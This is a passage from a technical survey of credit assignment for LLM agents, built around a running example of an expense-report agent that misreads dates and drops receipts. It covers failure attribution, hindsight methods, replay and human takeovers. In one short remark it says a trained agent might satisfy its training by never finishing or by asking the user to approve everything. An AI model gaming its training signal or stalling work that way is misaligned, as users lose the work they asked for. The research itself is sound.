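| Day-first dates, unreadable receipts listed, tax included | Dates and receipts | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.076 | 0.147 |
| Month-first dates, unreadable receipts left out, tax included | None | The rejected report | 0 |

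The score of an interpretation is the total belief in the intentions it rules out,

$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,\big[1 - \tilde{\ell}_i(x)\big] .$$

The date reading scores 0.587 + 0.147 = 0.73, leaving out receipts scores 0.220 + 0.147 = 0.37, and including tax scores 0.05. The scores add up to 1.15, which is the expected number of wrong interpretations. LOCI gives the user's real wish, in the fourth row, a belief of only 15%, but that belief counts toward both real mistakes, and both rank above the tax rule.

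LOCI then takes the highest-scoring interpretation it hasn't dealt with and compares the score with two thresholds. If the score is above the upper threshold, LOCI masks (deletes) the interpretation without asking the user. If the score is between the two, it verifies the interpretation with the user, and if the score is below the lower one, it keeps everything and resumes work. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.9, the agent would ask about the dates and learn that they are day-first, then ask about the unreadable receipts and learn that the user wants them listed. It would uncover both faults with these two questions, including the one the user had not noticed, and would leave the tax rule alone.

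The second fault is found only because Morosini and colleagues leave the scores unchanged when the user confirms a mistake. If LOCI updated the scores based on the user's answer about dates, only the first and fourth rows would remain. The mistake with the dates would then explain the rejection, so the rejection would no longer be evidence of any other mistake. The score for the receipts would fall to 0.076 / 0.380 = 0.20, and the agent would keep dropping them. Any diagnosis that stops once it has explained the complaint can miss a second fault in this way.

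### How well LOCI works and what it needs

Morosini and colleagues first tested LOCI on games of Twenty Questions in which they made the assistant misapply some answers. At the highest error rate, 50%, LOCI ranked an interpretation that was actually wrong first in 74.4% of failed games. The best baseline, which counts the intentions that would fit if a given interpretation were the only mistake, did so in 62.8%. A random ranking scored 54.9%, because about half the interpretations were wrong. LOCI's advantage comes from failures with several mistakes. At an error rate of 10%, LOCI and the counting rule were nearly level, at 50.9% and 50.0%, and with exactly one error the counting rule was slightly ahead.

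LOCI's performance also depends on the reliability setting, which matched the true error rate in the main tests. When half the interpretations were wrong but LOCI was set to treat 90% as right, it scored 64.3%, barely above the counting rule. At the correct setting of 0.5, with equal priors and $q_i = 1$, every intention gets the same weight, and LOCI ranks interpretations by how many intentions they rule out. That is a reasonable rule when half the interpretations are wrong, but it is much simpler than the full formula suggests.

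The results on repair are stronger. In free-form games where Llama 3.1 8B made its own mistakes, Morosini and colleagues counted every extra question, check and wrong guess after the first failure. In each of four domains, LOCI with its thresholds needed 46% to 79% fewer of these interactions than the strongest baseline. It averaged 8.1, against about 20 for the baselines that ranked interpretations differently and checked them one by one. When Llama ranked its own likely errors and both approaches verified every suspect, Llama's ranking took 21.2 interactions and LOCI's took 12.5. The simulated user always answered the checks correctly, but real users will sometimes get them wrong.

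LOCI can find only mistakes that somebody anticipated. If the developer never included "unreadable receipts listed" among the possible wishes, the second and fourth rows disappear and leaving out receipts scores zero, however often users complain. An error in adding up the March receipts would get no score either, because it is not an interpretation of what the user wants. LOCI also assumes that the user's wish stays fixed, so it would count a change of mind as an error by the assistant.

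Morosini and colleagues use the scores to repair conversations. A developer could also use them to assign blame in training, which would give 0.73 to step 6, 0.37 to step 22 and almost nothing to the other steps.

### Asking a language model which step went wrong

A language model can look for the mistake without a list of intentions. It can read the whole transcript and name a step, go through the steps one at a time and stop at the first it judges to be the mistake, or repeatedly halve the transcript, keeping the half it judges to contain the mistake. Researchers measure its accuracy on failed runs in which people have labeled the mistake. The best-known collection is Who&When, from 2025, which has 184 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original results on Who&When as 25.5%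 of faulty steps found in one part of the collection and 8.8% in the other.

Newer models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of the shorter runs, which average 9 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the longer runs, which average 29 steps, with 39.3%. The percentages for the longer runs fit a test set of 28, which would mean Opus 4.8 got 11 runs right and the newer Opus 5 got 10.

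Some of the labels are also doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 26 of the 58 longer runs in the full collection crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a call. In 25 runs, the experiment's script supplied the final answer, but the benchmark's labels still put an agent at fault in each one.

Accuracy drops further on long tasks. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs labeled by people. The runs average 156 recorded steps, with a median of 48 steps after the original mistake. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found the exact step where the mistake occurred in 13.2% of runs. The paper's own method summarizes the run in pieces, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and checks whether an earlier instruction already contained the error. This raised accuracy to 24.1%.

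People find the task hard too. When two annotators labeled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports much better agreement on its own 486 failures, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 on customer-service tasks and 0.67 on longer coding tasks. The low agreement on the long runs may therefore reflect the tasks and the labeling rules as much as the annotators.

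A model may also hold information that its answer doesn't reveal. On the shorter Who&When runs, Zheng and colleagues found that prompting Qwen 7B identified the right step in at most 14.3% of cases, while a linear classifier using the model's activations identified it in 47.6%. The classifier was trained on labeled failures and the prompted model was not, so part of the classifier's lead may come from learning the annotators' habits.

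For training, the pattern of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. Errors from uniform credit largely cancel over many attempts. But if a judge consistently blames the same kind of sound step, those errors don't cancel, and the agent learns to avoid that kind of step.

### First error, decisive error and last chance to recover

Annotators and judges also disagree because "the step that went wrong" can mean at least three things. The first error is the earliest step that contains a mistake, even if the agent fixed it later. The decisive error is usually the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps can meet this test, which is why benchmarks take the earliest. The last chance to recover is the final step at which the agent could still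 have reached the goal.

The test for a decisive error works only if one fix is enough. In the expense report, reading the dates correctly still leaves 12 receipts missing, and listing the receipts still leaves the dates wrong, so neither step counts as decisive if the report has to be fully correct. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for the earliest relevant error that remains unrepaired at the end, which is step 6. But that single label assigns no blame to step 22.

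Another solution is to create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to Who&When, replays part of a successful run and then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), a run enters the benchmark only if the inserted error turned success into failure. That makes the labels reliable, but the runs average just 7.5 steps, and an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes on its own.

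An agent's last chance to recover often doesn't coincide with a particular mistake. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 τ-bench failures by Llama-3.1-8B for an action that put the goal out of reach, and found one in only 66. In the rest, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and their convention was to label the point where it gave up as the last chance to recover. Naming the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three of their test sets. Language models did worse because they tended to name an earlier cause. Much of what looked like poor diagnosis came from a different idea of which step to name. When Naagarajan and Streif explained the convention to one model, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

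The choice of definition determines what the agent learns in training. Suppose the expense agent had also opened last year's folder at step 3 and gone back to the right one at step 4.

| Step charged | In the expense report | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| First error | Step 3, the wrong folder | To avoid a slip that did no harm |
| Earliest unrepaired error | Step 6, the misread dates | To read dates day-first |
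| Last chance to recover | Step 40, handing over the report | To check dates and count receipts before finishing |

The last row has the broadest benefit, since a final check could catch both faults and others like them. But if training only discourages handing over a faulty report, without showing the agent how to check it, the agent can comply by never finishing or by asking the user to approve everything.

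### Training on the mistake itself

Intervention Training (*InT*; Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a model its own failed attempt at a math problem and a correct reference solution. The model checks its attempt step by step, finds the first error, and writes a single replacement step. The researchers discard replacements that give away the final answer, train the model on the original steps before the error followed by the replacement, and then continue with ordinary reinforcement learning. The training example leaves out the mistake and everything after it, so sound early steps aren't penalized for the failure.

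They tested the replacements on 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. When the model continued from its original mistake, 0.07% of new attempts succeeded. Letting it try again from just before the mistake made no difference. With the replacement step, 1.56% succeeded, and the number of problems solved at least once rose from 29 to 80. Most problems remained unsolved, but a model can learn from even rare successes through reinforcement learning. After the full training, accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, was nearly 14 points above the original model's.

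The success rate fell from 1.56% to 0.17% when the model had to find and fix the error without a reference solution. By analogy, a corrected expense report from the user gives the model something to compare its work with, while "March is wrong" leaves it close to having no reference at all. Choosing the first error also suits mathematics better than it suits agent tasks, because a false line in mathematics usually invalidates whatever depends on it, while agents more often make mistakes they can undo.

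*PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines a pivotal mistake as an action that increases the number of steps the agent would need to finish the task, or makes the task impossible. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, a program can calculate this number exactly. Across three models, 59% of failed attempts contained a pivotal mistake, and the first typically came 8 to 12 turns into an attempt, with a limit of 30 turns.

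Qwen3-8B's failed runs, when restarted from the first pivotal mistake, succeeded 8% of the time without help and 59% of the time with the mistake corrected. They succeeded only 17% of the time when one later turn was corrected instead. But when the mistake was left in place and the right action was chosen for the next two turns, they succeeded 58% of the time. Recovering from the mistake therefore worked almost as well as preventing it, and an agent that learns only to avoid mistakes doesn't learn to recover.

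PivotOPD therefore trains the agent both to act better at the pivot and to recover afterward. Since most tasks have no program that can calculate the distance to the goal, a larger model reads each attempt and its outcome, picks up to five suspicious turns, and suggests a better action for each. A turn counts as pivotal if the agent's action differed from the suggested one. In 77.8% of failed ALFWorld attempts, at least one of these turns was within one turn of the true first pivot, compared with about 31% for randomly chosen turns. Copies of the agent that receive hints then supply the target responses for training, both for the better action at the pivot and for recovery actions in the next one or two turns.

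With Qwen3-1.7B, PivotOPD solved 73.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 68.2% for the best of 13 other methods and 42.7% for GRPO. Giving the same hints at random turns lowered this to 62.6%, so a good part of the gain comes from finding the right turns. The benefit of recovery training is less clear. A version trained only on prevention reached 72.5% on ALFWorld, but recovery training helped much more in an online-shopping task. On real software issues from SWE-Bench Verified, PivotOPD raised a different model's success rate by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for standard distillation, which trains on every turn.

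All these tasks had an automatic measure of success. In the expense report, the larger model would have to judge what counts as progress. PivotOPD also looks for pivotal mistakes in successful attempts, so it could flag the dropped receipts in a report that the user had accepted. But it would be using the larger model's standard for a good expense report. If the user wanted unreadable receipts left out, the training would teach the agent to include them.

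## Estimating how much each step changed the final judgment

Training requires knowing how much the final judgment depended on the faulty step, not just which step was faulty. In principle, a developer can measure this by returning the agent to that step, having it finish the task many times after the original action and many times after a different one, and comparing how often the user accepts the result.

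Take step 6 of the expense report, where the agent reads the dates. Suppose the user would accept 80% of the finished reports if the agent read the dates day-first and 10% if it read them month-first. Suppose also that this agent reads them month-first 70% of the time. The value of the state just before step 6 is then

$$V = 0.3 \times 0.80 + 0.7 \times 0.10 = 0.31 .$$

Reading the dates day-first has an advantage of $0.80 - 0.31 = +0.49$, and reading them month-first has an advantage of $0.10 - 0.31 = -0.21$. The month-first misreading ruins nine reports in ten, but its advantage is only $-0.21$ because this agent would probably have misread the dates anyway. The credit for a step therefore depends on how often the agent makes each choice, as well as on the step itself.

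Repeating the task many times for every step is expensive, so most methods estimate these numbers from attempts the agent has already made.

### Predicting the verdict along the way

Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced return redistribution in *RUDDER* (2018). Their method trains a recurrent neural network to predict an attempt's final return from the steps so far. Each step then receives the change in that prediction,

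$$c_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1},$$

where $\hat g_t$ is the prediction after the network has seen the state and action of step $t$. With a perfect predictor, the prediction for the expense report falls from 0.31 to 0.10 when the agent reads the dates month-first, so step 6 gets $-0.21$. The correct addition at step 15 leaves the prediction where it was and gets zero. The changes add up to the last prediction minus the first. Redistribution therefore moves the reward to earlier steps without altering which policy is best, as does potential-based shaping, an older technique for adding step rewards.

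RUDDER's speed advantage grows with the delay. At a delay setting of 10 in the paper's tests, ordinary Monte Carlo learning took about 3 times as long as RUDDER, and Q-learning took about 19 times as long. At a setting of 35, Monte Carlo took 13 times as long and Q-learning took 100 times as long.

A real predictor's estimate may not drop until after the step that caused the problem, however. Suppose the predictor has learned that users reject reports with a low March total, but not that month-first dates cause the low total. Its prediction then drops at the step that computes the total, so that step gets the lower score. Chance events also change the prediction. If the tool call at step 5 happens to return a damaged file, the prediction falls at step 6, when the network receives the file, and whatever the agent does at step 6 gets a lower score.

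Later methods skip the running prediction and fit a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the return. The simplest one described in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) gives every step an equal share, which is uniform credit again.

### How likely was the action, given the outcome?

Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues took a different approach in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019). They asked how often the agent had taken an action in those attempts that ended a certain way. Let $h(a \mid s, \text{accept})$ be the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that the user later accepted the report. Bayes' rule gives

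$$P(\text{accept} \mid s,a) = \frac{h(a \mid s,\text{accept})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, P(\text{accept} \mid s) .$$

If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, the left-hand side is $Q(s,a)$ and the last factor is $V(s)$. Subtracting $V(s)$ from both sides gives the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = \left(\frac{h(a \mid s,\text{accept})}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\right) V(s) .$$

In the example, day-first readings account for 0.24 of the 0.31 total acceptance, so $h$ is 0.774. Dividing by the prior probability of 0.3 gives 2.58, and $(2.58 - 1) \times 0.31 = +0.49$, as before. For month-first readings the ratio is $0.226/0.7 = 0.32$, which gives $-0.21$.

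An action that doesn't affect the judgment is as common among accepted reports as among all reports, so its ratio is 1 and its credit is zero, however close to the end it comes. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* treats closeness in time as only a heuristic, and in one of its test tasks the earliest decision matters most. The ratio is also fairly easy to learn. As *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, a developer can use ordinary supervised learning to train a model to predict the action from the state and what came later.

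If rewards arrive at several points, the method weights each later reward by the ratio for the state in which it arrived. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) adds that the reward for the step itself needs a separate estimate.

Conditioning on a detailed later state can create false credit. Suppose the agent names its file "report-final" half the time. The finished workspace shows the name, so given that workspace the probability of the choice is 1, the ratio is 2, and the file name gets credit for the user's approval. COCOA (Counterfactual Contribution Analysis), which Alexander Meulemans and colleagues introduced in 2023, conditions on the rewarding event instead. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) gives its credit for an action as

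$$w = \frac{P(u' \mid s,a)}{P(u' \mid s)} - 1 ,$$

where $u'$ describes the event, typically the reward. For acceptance after a day-first reading this is $0.80/0.31 - 1 = 1.58$, and the file name gets zero. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) also credits COCOA with reducing this kind of false credit.

In COCOA, the developer chooses the event, which can be more specific when it is based on a comment rather than a rejection. If the event is "the user says March is wrong", a clumsy chart that led to other rejections gets no blame. But the 12 dropped receipts get blame only to the extent that they make this complaint more likely.

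### A language model as the hindsight estimator

An agent's actions are pieces of text, and learning a separate hindsight model for every possible text is hard. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own model instead. After an attempt ends, the paper's method, HCAPO, adds the outcome to the prompt for each step and measures the probability the model now assigns to the action it took. The model only scores existing text, so this takes about 8.3% of the training time.

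HCAPO averages the log-probabilities over the action's tokens, which stops long actions from scoring lower merely because they are long, and turns the average back into a score $\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)$. It then computes

$$\rho_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)},\, C_{\min},\, C_{\max}\right)$$

and multiplies the attempt's discounted return by $\rho_t$. After normalizing the result across the group, HCAPO adds it to the usual GRPO advantage. In successful attempts it discards negative hindsight terms, so a sound step loses nothing if the model underrates it.

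HCAPO departs from the derivation by dividing by the average hindsight score of all the steps in the attempt, whereas Hindsight Credit Assignment divides by the action's own prior probability. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) points out this difference, which can have a large effect. Suppose the outcome raises the probability of a day-first reading from 0.30 to 0.77, while opening the next receipt has a probability of 0.95 with or without it. The correct ratios are about 2.6 and 1.0. If the attempt's average hindsight score is 0.90, HCAPO computes 0.86 and 1.06, so the routine step gets more credit than the choice that made the report acceptable.

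RELACE scores each action with and without the outcome in the prompt and uses the ratio of the two scores. It also compares actions taken in matching states. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it solved 96.35% of tasks in ALFWorld, the household text game, compared with 87.0% for HCAPO. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the corrected ratio.

HCAPO has a more basic problem with rejections. Its hindsight term multiplies the return by a ratio, and a rejected report has a return of zero, so the term is zero for every step. It can't separate the misread dates from the sound steps in the same report, and any distinction has to come from reports the user accepted. RELACE has the same limitation.

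HCAPO also shortened agents' attempts in WebShop, a simulated online store, to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the agent dropping redundant actions. In a task like the expense report, a final check that finds no errors could look just as redundant in hindsight.

### Comparing actions at a repeated state

Group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO), which Lang Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no hindsight probabilities. It looks for steps at which the agent saw the same observation, in the same attempt or in different ones, and compares the returns that followed:

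$$A^S_t = \frac{g_t - \mathrm{mean}(g_{\mathcal G})}{\mathrm{std}(g_{\mathcal G})} .$$

Here $g_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$, and $\mathcal G$ is the set of matching steps. GiGPO adds this to the advantage for the whole attempt.

Suppose eight attempts reach the same folder of receipts. Two read the dates day-first, and the user accepts both. Six read them month-first, and the user happens to accept one. Ignoring discounting, the mean return is 0.375, so each accepted attempt gets $+1.29$ for this step and each rejected one gets $-0.77$. The accepted month-first attempt also gets $+1.29$, because GiGPO compares individual returns and doesn't average them by action first.

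Matching works well in ALFWorld, where an agent may face the same closed cupboard many times. In the expense report, each attempt soon has its own notes and half-finished tables, so few states after step 6 would match. States that did match could still differ, because two attempts can list the same totals after dropping different receipts.

The success rates below are for Qwen2.5-7B. Tan and colleagues took their baselines from earlier papers. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) quotes stronger baselines from a later paper.

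| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, as quoted by Tan and colleagues | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO, as quoted by Huo and colleagues | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO, as quoted by Tan and colleagues | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, as quoted by Huo and colleagues | 94.3% | 78.4% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |

HCAPO's lead over GRPO shrinks from 13.8 points to 8.1 on ALFWorld and disappears on WebShop when measured against the later figures. This comparison is rough because the setups may differ in details such as step limits, but a good part of the reported gain seems to depend on how well GRPO was tuned.

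Step-level credit can also do worse than uniform credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared mixtures of GiGPO's two terms on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The success rate was 85.94% with only the whole-attempt term, 84.60% with only the step term, and 93.05% with an equal mixture. The paper's own method, which gives the step term more weight where the agent's response was less predictable, reached 96.88%. Shuffling those weights among the steps of an attempt, so that finer credit went to the wrong steps, lowered success to 88.54%, below the result from weighting all steps alike in the equal mixture.

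### Running the task again from a saved state

Records of past attempts aren't always enough to determine even the direction of an effect. Zhang's survey of credit assignment proves this with a small example, adapted here to expense reports. Suppose an unlogged setting tells the agent each user's date format, the agent always follows it, and the users always accept the result. The log can't show what would have happened with the other format. Reading dates day-first might work for everyone while reading them month-first fails for day-first users, or the reverse might be true. Day-first reading is the better general habit in the first case and the worse one in the second, but both cases produce the same log.

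Restoring the state before a step and trying both the original action and an alternative shows how much the choice changed the final judgment, provided that both branches continue with the same policy and the same judge scores both. The restored state has to include the environment, because feeding the old transcript back to the model doesn't recover a file the agent has overwritten.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step in a failed run, redoes the steps after it, and counts the original step as responsible if any of three replacements leads to success. It repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failed runs. On grade-school math problems, it repaired 52.4% of failures, compared with 21.3% for a model that reflected on its failure and answered again. On short Python programs, it repaired 41.2%, while a model that revised its own answer repaired 80.3% but made larger changes.

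Many of these repairs are weaker evidence than a real replay, because on the two web-search benchmarks a language model predicted how the changed run would have ended. The repair prompts also included the correct answer as a reference. Removing the answer lowered performance by 21 points on SealQA Hard, where the full method had repaired only 21.9% of failures. The yes-or-no score is also coarse. For example, step 39 of the expense report would count as responsible if some replacement for it rechecked the dates.

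In *Causal Agent Replay*, Jaineet Shah (2026) has the agent choose again at a step instead of giving it a better action. The agent then also makes new choices at every later step, which can make an earlier step appear responsible for a later error. In the expense report, rerunning from step 3 gives the agent another chance to read the dates correctly at step 6, and acceptance rises from 10% to 31%. Rerunning from step 6 also gives 31%, so the two steps appear equally responsible. Shah therefore blames the latest step from which rerunning still makes a clear difference. The rule correctly picks step 6, because from step 7 on the dates are already wrong and acceptance stays at 10%.

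Two faults can also hide each other's effects, as the dates and the receipts do when the report has to be fully correct. The Shapley value solves this by averaging a step's effect over every order in which someone could make the repairs. In either order, the first repair has no effect and the second has the full effect, so each fault gets half the blame. In a synthetic test where failure required two errors together, Shah's estimates for them were 0.44 and 0.45, which sum to 0.89, close to the true total of 0.91. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the method samples some of the orders.

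### Learning from replays with FACT

Replaying every step of every training attempt would take far too much computation. *FACT* (Yan, Lin et al., 2026) replays a sample of steps and trains a model to estimate the effects of the rest. It applies this method to agents that edit videos, where the effect of an early choice of clips may not be clear until someone watches the finished film.

At a sampled step, FACT restores the project's files and timeline. It runs the agent's own action and several alternatives that the same model proposes, each in a separate copy of the restored project. A frozen copy of the policy then finishes every version, and an AI judge scores the results. The difference between two actions' average scores estimates the difference between their $Q$ values.

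An action can also be sound but go badly when a tool fails. FACT separates the two causes:

$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = \underbrace{Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)}_{\text{action contribution}} + \underbrace{V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{execution residual}} .$$

Suppose the expense agent reads the dates day-first, which usually gives a 0.80 chance of acceptance, but the tool skips a page and the chance is only 0.60. The total change is $0.60 - 0.31 = +0.29$, the sum of $+0.49$ for the action and $-0.20$ for the tool. FACT uses only the $+0.49$ to update the policy. It measures the residual by executing the same action several times and comparing the outcomes. The residual averages zero for any given action.

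A learned critic extends these measurements to steps without replays. It predicts the tool's response and the new state of the project, estimates the final score from that prediction, and subtracts the estimated value before the action. Yan and colleagues train three such models and treat their disagreement as part of the uncertainty $u_t$. They then multiply the average estimated advantage by

$$w_t = \frac{S_g}{S_g + \mathrm{MSE}_g(u_t)} .$$

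$S_g$ is the average squared effect of actions at that stage of editing, and $\mathrm{MSE}_g(u_t)$ is the expected squared error of an estimate with uncertainty $u_t$. Both come from replays on videos held out from the critic's training. If the two are equal, the weight is one half, and an estimated advantage of $-0.21$ becomes $-0.105$. A larger expected error shrinks the update further.

Yan and colleagues tested FACT on LongEditBench, a benchmark they built with 337 editing requests for 21 long videos. An AI judge scores each result from 1 to 5, and a request that produces no valid video scores zero.

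| Training | 2B model | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 1.845 | 1.939 | 2.091 |
| GRPO | 1.748 | 2.072 | 2.114 |
| Best method other than FACT | 1.926 | 2.114 | 2.129 |
| FACT | 1.975 | 2.119 | 2.210 |

FACT came first at every model size, but it led by only 0.005 points at 4B. Human editors scored 3.20 on a small subset. At 9B, removing the calibration weight lowered FACT's score to 2.110, about the same as GRPO's. Replacing its critic with Direct-Q, which predicts the final score directly, gave 2.092, the same as no training. Replay data alone therefore helped little, and the gain depended on how the critic used it.

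Of the 337 requests, 84 are follow-ups that, like corrections, ask for a change to the finished video. FACT met both the new request and the earlier ones that still applied in only 4 of these (4.8%). GSPO, a relative of GRPO, had the same success rate.

Yan and colleagues also checked the critic's estimates against replays of held-out videos. With the 9B model, FACT got the direction of strong effects right 92.3% of the time and Direct-Q 76.9%, which is consistent with 12 and 10 correct out of 13. Another table in the paper gives Direct-Q 73.3%. FACT's mean squared error was 0.090 and Direct-Q's was 0.109. However, the test covered only five source videos, and the intervals for the difference include zero. With smaller models, the direction was right only 56.5% and 58.1% of the time, little better than guessing.

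In one case, FACT correctly predicted the best of three actions taken from the same saved project but ranked the other two in the wrong order. Recalling relevant segments scored 0.313 above the average of the three, analyzing the video scored at the average, and cutting clips in bulk scored 0.313 below it. FACT predicted $+0.302$, $-0.161$ and $-0.141$, respectively.

The tests closest to the expense report used spreadsheets. On 2,722 SpreadsheetBench tasks, the FACT-trained model solved 32.33% and the GRPO-trained model 29.57%. Both started from 7.94%. On the harder SpreadsheetBench 2, every model solved 1 task in 61, including the one that had no reinforcement learning.

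### When replay is impossible, noisy or misleading

A developer can restore a folder of receipts, but cannot undo an email the agent has sent or a payment it has made. Measuring the effect of such steps requires a simulated mail server or bank, so the accuracy of the measurement depends on the accuracy of the simulation. Shah excludes real tools with side effects for this reason.

Measuring a step's effect can take many runs even when the step is reversible. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) ran 27,520 continuations to study 172 steps in ALFWorld. At each step, it tested the original action and four alternatives, with 16 runs per action, and then repeated everything independently. Testing all 40 steps of one expense report in the same way, without the repetition, would take 3,200 runs.

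Even this left most effects uncertain. The two sets of replays agreed fairly well on the size of the effects (correlation 0.736), but much less on how the 172 steps ranked (rank correlation 0.330). Rankings within single attempts were more consistent, with a median rank correlation of 0.600, but the study could calculate this for only 29 of the 43 attempts. In one set of replays, only 3 of the 172 steps had an effect clearly different from zero. Sixteen runs per action would be enough to detect an effect as large as that of the misread dates, which lowers acceptance from 80% to 10%, but most steps have much smaller effects.

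Haiyue Zhang also compared replay with credit scores that take less computation. A score adapted from HCAPO had a median rank correlation of 0.019 with the effects measured by replay, and scores from a larger language model acting as a judge had a correlation of 0.114. These tests used only three replays per action, so noise in the replays may partly explain the low correlations.

The same study used the HCAPO-style score to choose where to intervene in 30 failed attempts, then used replay to find a good alternative at that step. This raised success by 8.54 points compared with repeating the original action. Choosing the step at random and searching for an alternative in the same way worked almost as well, with the score ahead by only 3.33 points (interval $-2.1$ to $+13.3$). Most of the improvement apparently came from trying alternatives, so the 8.54-point gain alone is weak evidence that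 the score chooses good steps.

HCAPO's training gains may still be real, since a score can help training without ranking steps correctly. Haiyue Zhang also tested whether hindsight information helps training, but the result was inconclusive. Adding it raised the success rate by 1.56 points after three updates and lowered it by 1.56 after six. Only 7 of the 96 groups contained both successes and failures, so the method had few chances to help.

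Someone also has to judge the results of each replay, and no user will read 3,200 expense reports, so an AI would have to do it. In FACT, the AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with human ratings of 36 videos, and the human graders often disagreed with one another.

A perfect imitation of the user would reintroduce the problem of partial corrections. Suppose that, when the dates are right, the user accepts 81% of reports that silently omit the unreadable receipts and 71% of those that list them. If the agent omits them 90% of the time, the value of the state is 0.80, so omitting them has an advantage of $+0.01$ and listing them has an advantage of $-0.09$. These advantages are correct, but training on them would make the agent list unreadable receipts even less often.

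## Dividing credit when a person takes over or the agent repairs its work

The methods so far assume that the agent took every step between the fault and the verdict. But a user who sees the agent sorting receipts into the wrong months may take over, re-sort them and hand the task back, or may point out the problem and have the agent repair its report. The result then depends on both the fault and the repair, and a single score for the attempt doesn't separate their effects.

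Suppose the user takes over after step 30, re-sorts the receipts in four steps, and lets the agent do the last six. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with applying the outcome to every step in such cases. If the user accepts the report, uniform credit rewards the behavior that made the takeover necessary. In the earlier GRPO group with six successes out of eight, the misread dates would get $+0.58$. If the report fails, perhaps because the accounts department notices the 12 missing receipts, the user's correct re-sorting would get $-1.73$.

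Collecting more data doesn't separate the agent's performance from the user's help. If users rescue every report with misread dates, those reports succeed as often as the others, and the estimated advantage of misreading a date approaches zero. That estimate is accurate for the agent and user working together, but the developer wants to know how the agent would have done alone, and the outcome of a rescued attempt can't show that.

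### Copying the person or avoiding the takeover

A takeover divides a trajectory into the agent's steps before it, the person's steps, and the agent's steps afterward. Methods for learning from takeovers differ mainly in how they treat each part.

Methods for learning from human takeovers grew out of imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert. A policy trained only on the expert's own runs will eventually make a small mistake, reach a state the expert never visited, and make worse mistakes there. Its total error can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) to limit this growth. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the answers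 collected so far. With DAgger, total error grows only in proportion to the task's length.

If a person gives the right action for every step, there is no credit left to assign, but few people could label that many steps. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a 30-second robot task with 20 commands a second would need 600 labels per attempt. In DAgger, a weighted coin toss can also decide at each moment whether the expert's action or the learner's takes effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that human drivers experience this as a lag in the steering and start to overcorrect. Their version lets the person take over at will and keep control until handing it back. In simulated driving, it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger.

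Mandlekar and colleagues built on this with intervention-weighted regression, which copies the agent's steps as well as the person's. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback), which treats the takeover itself as a punishment.

| Method | Agent's steps before the takeover | Person's steps | Agent's steps afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discarded | Copied | Discarded |
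| Intervention-weighted regression | Copied at low weight | Copied at high weight | Copied at low weight |
| RLIF | Reward of −1 for the last step, 0 for the others | Reward of 0 | Reward of 0 unless the person takes over again |

HG-DAgger would learn from the expense report how to re-sort misdated receipts, but not how to read the dates correctly, because step 6 is not in its training data. Kelly and colleagues say the method doesn't suit tasks in which the person can't quickly notice and react to danger, and someone supervising an office agent usually can't.

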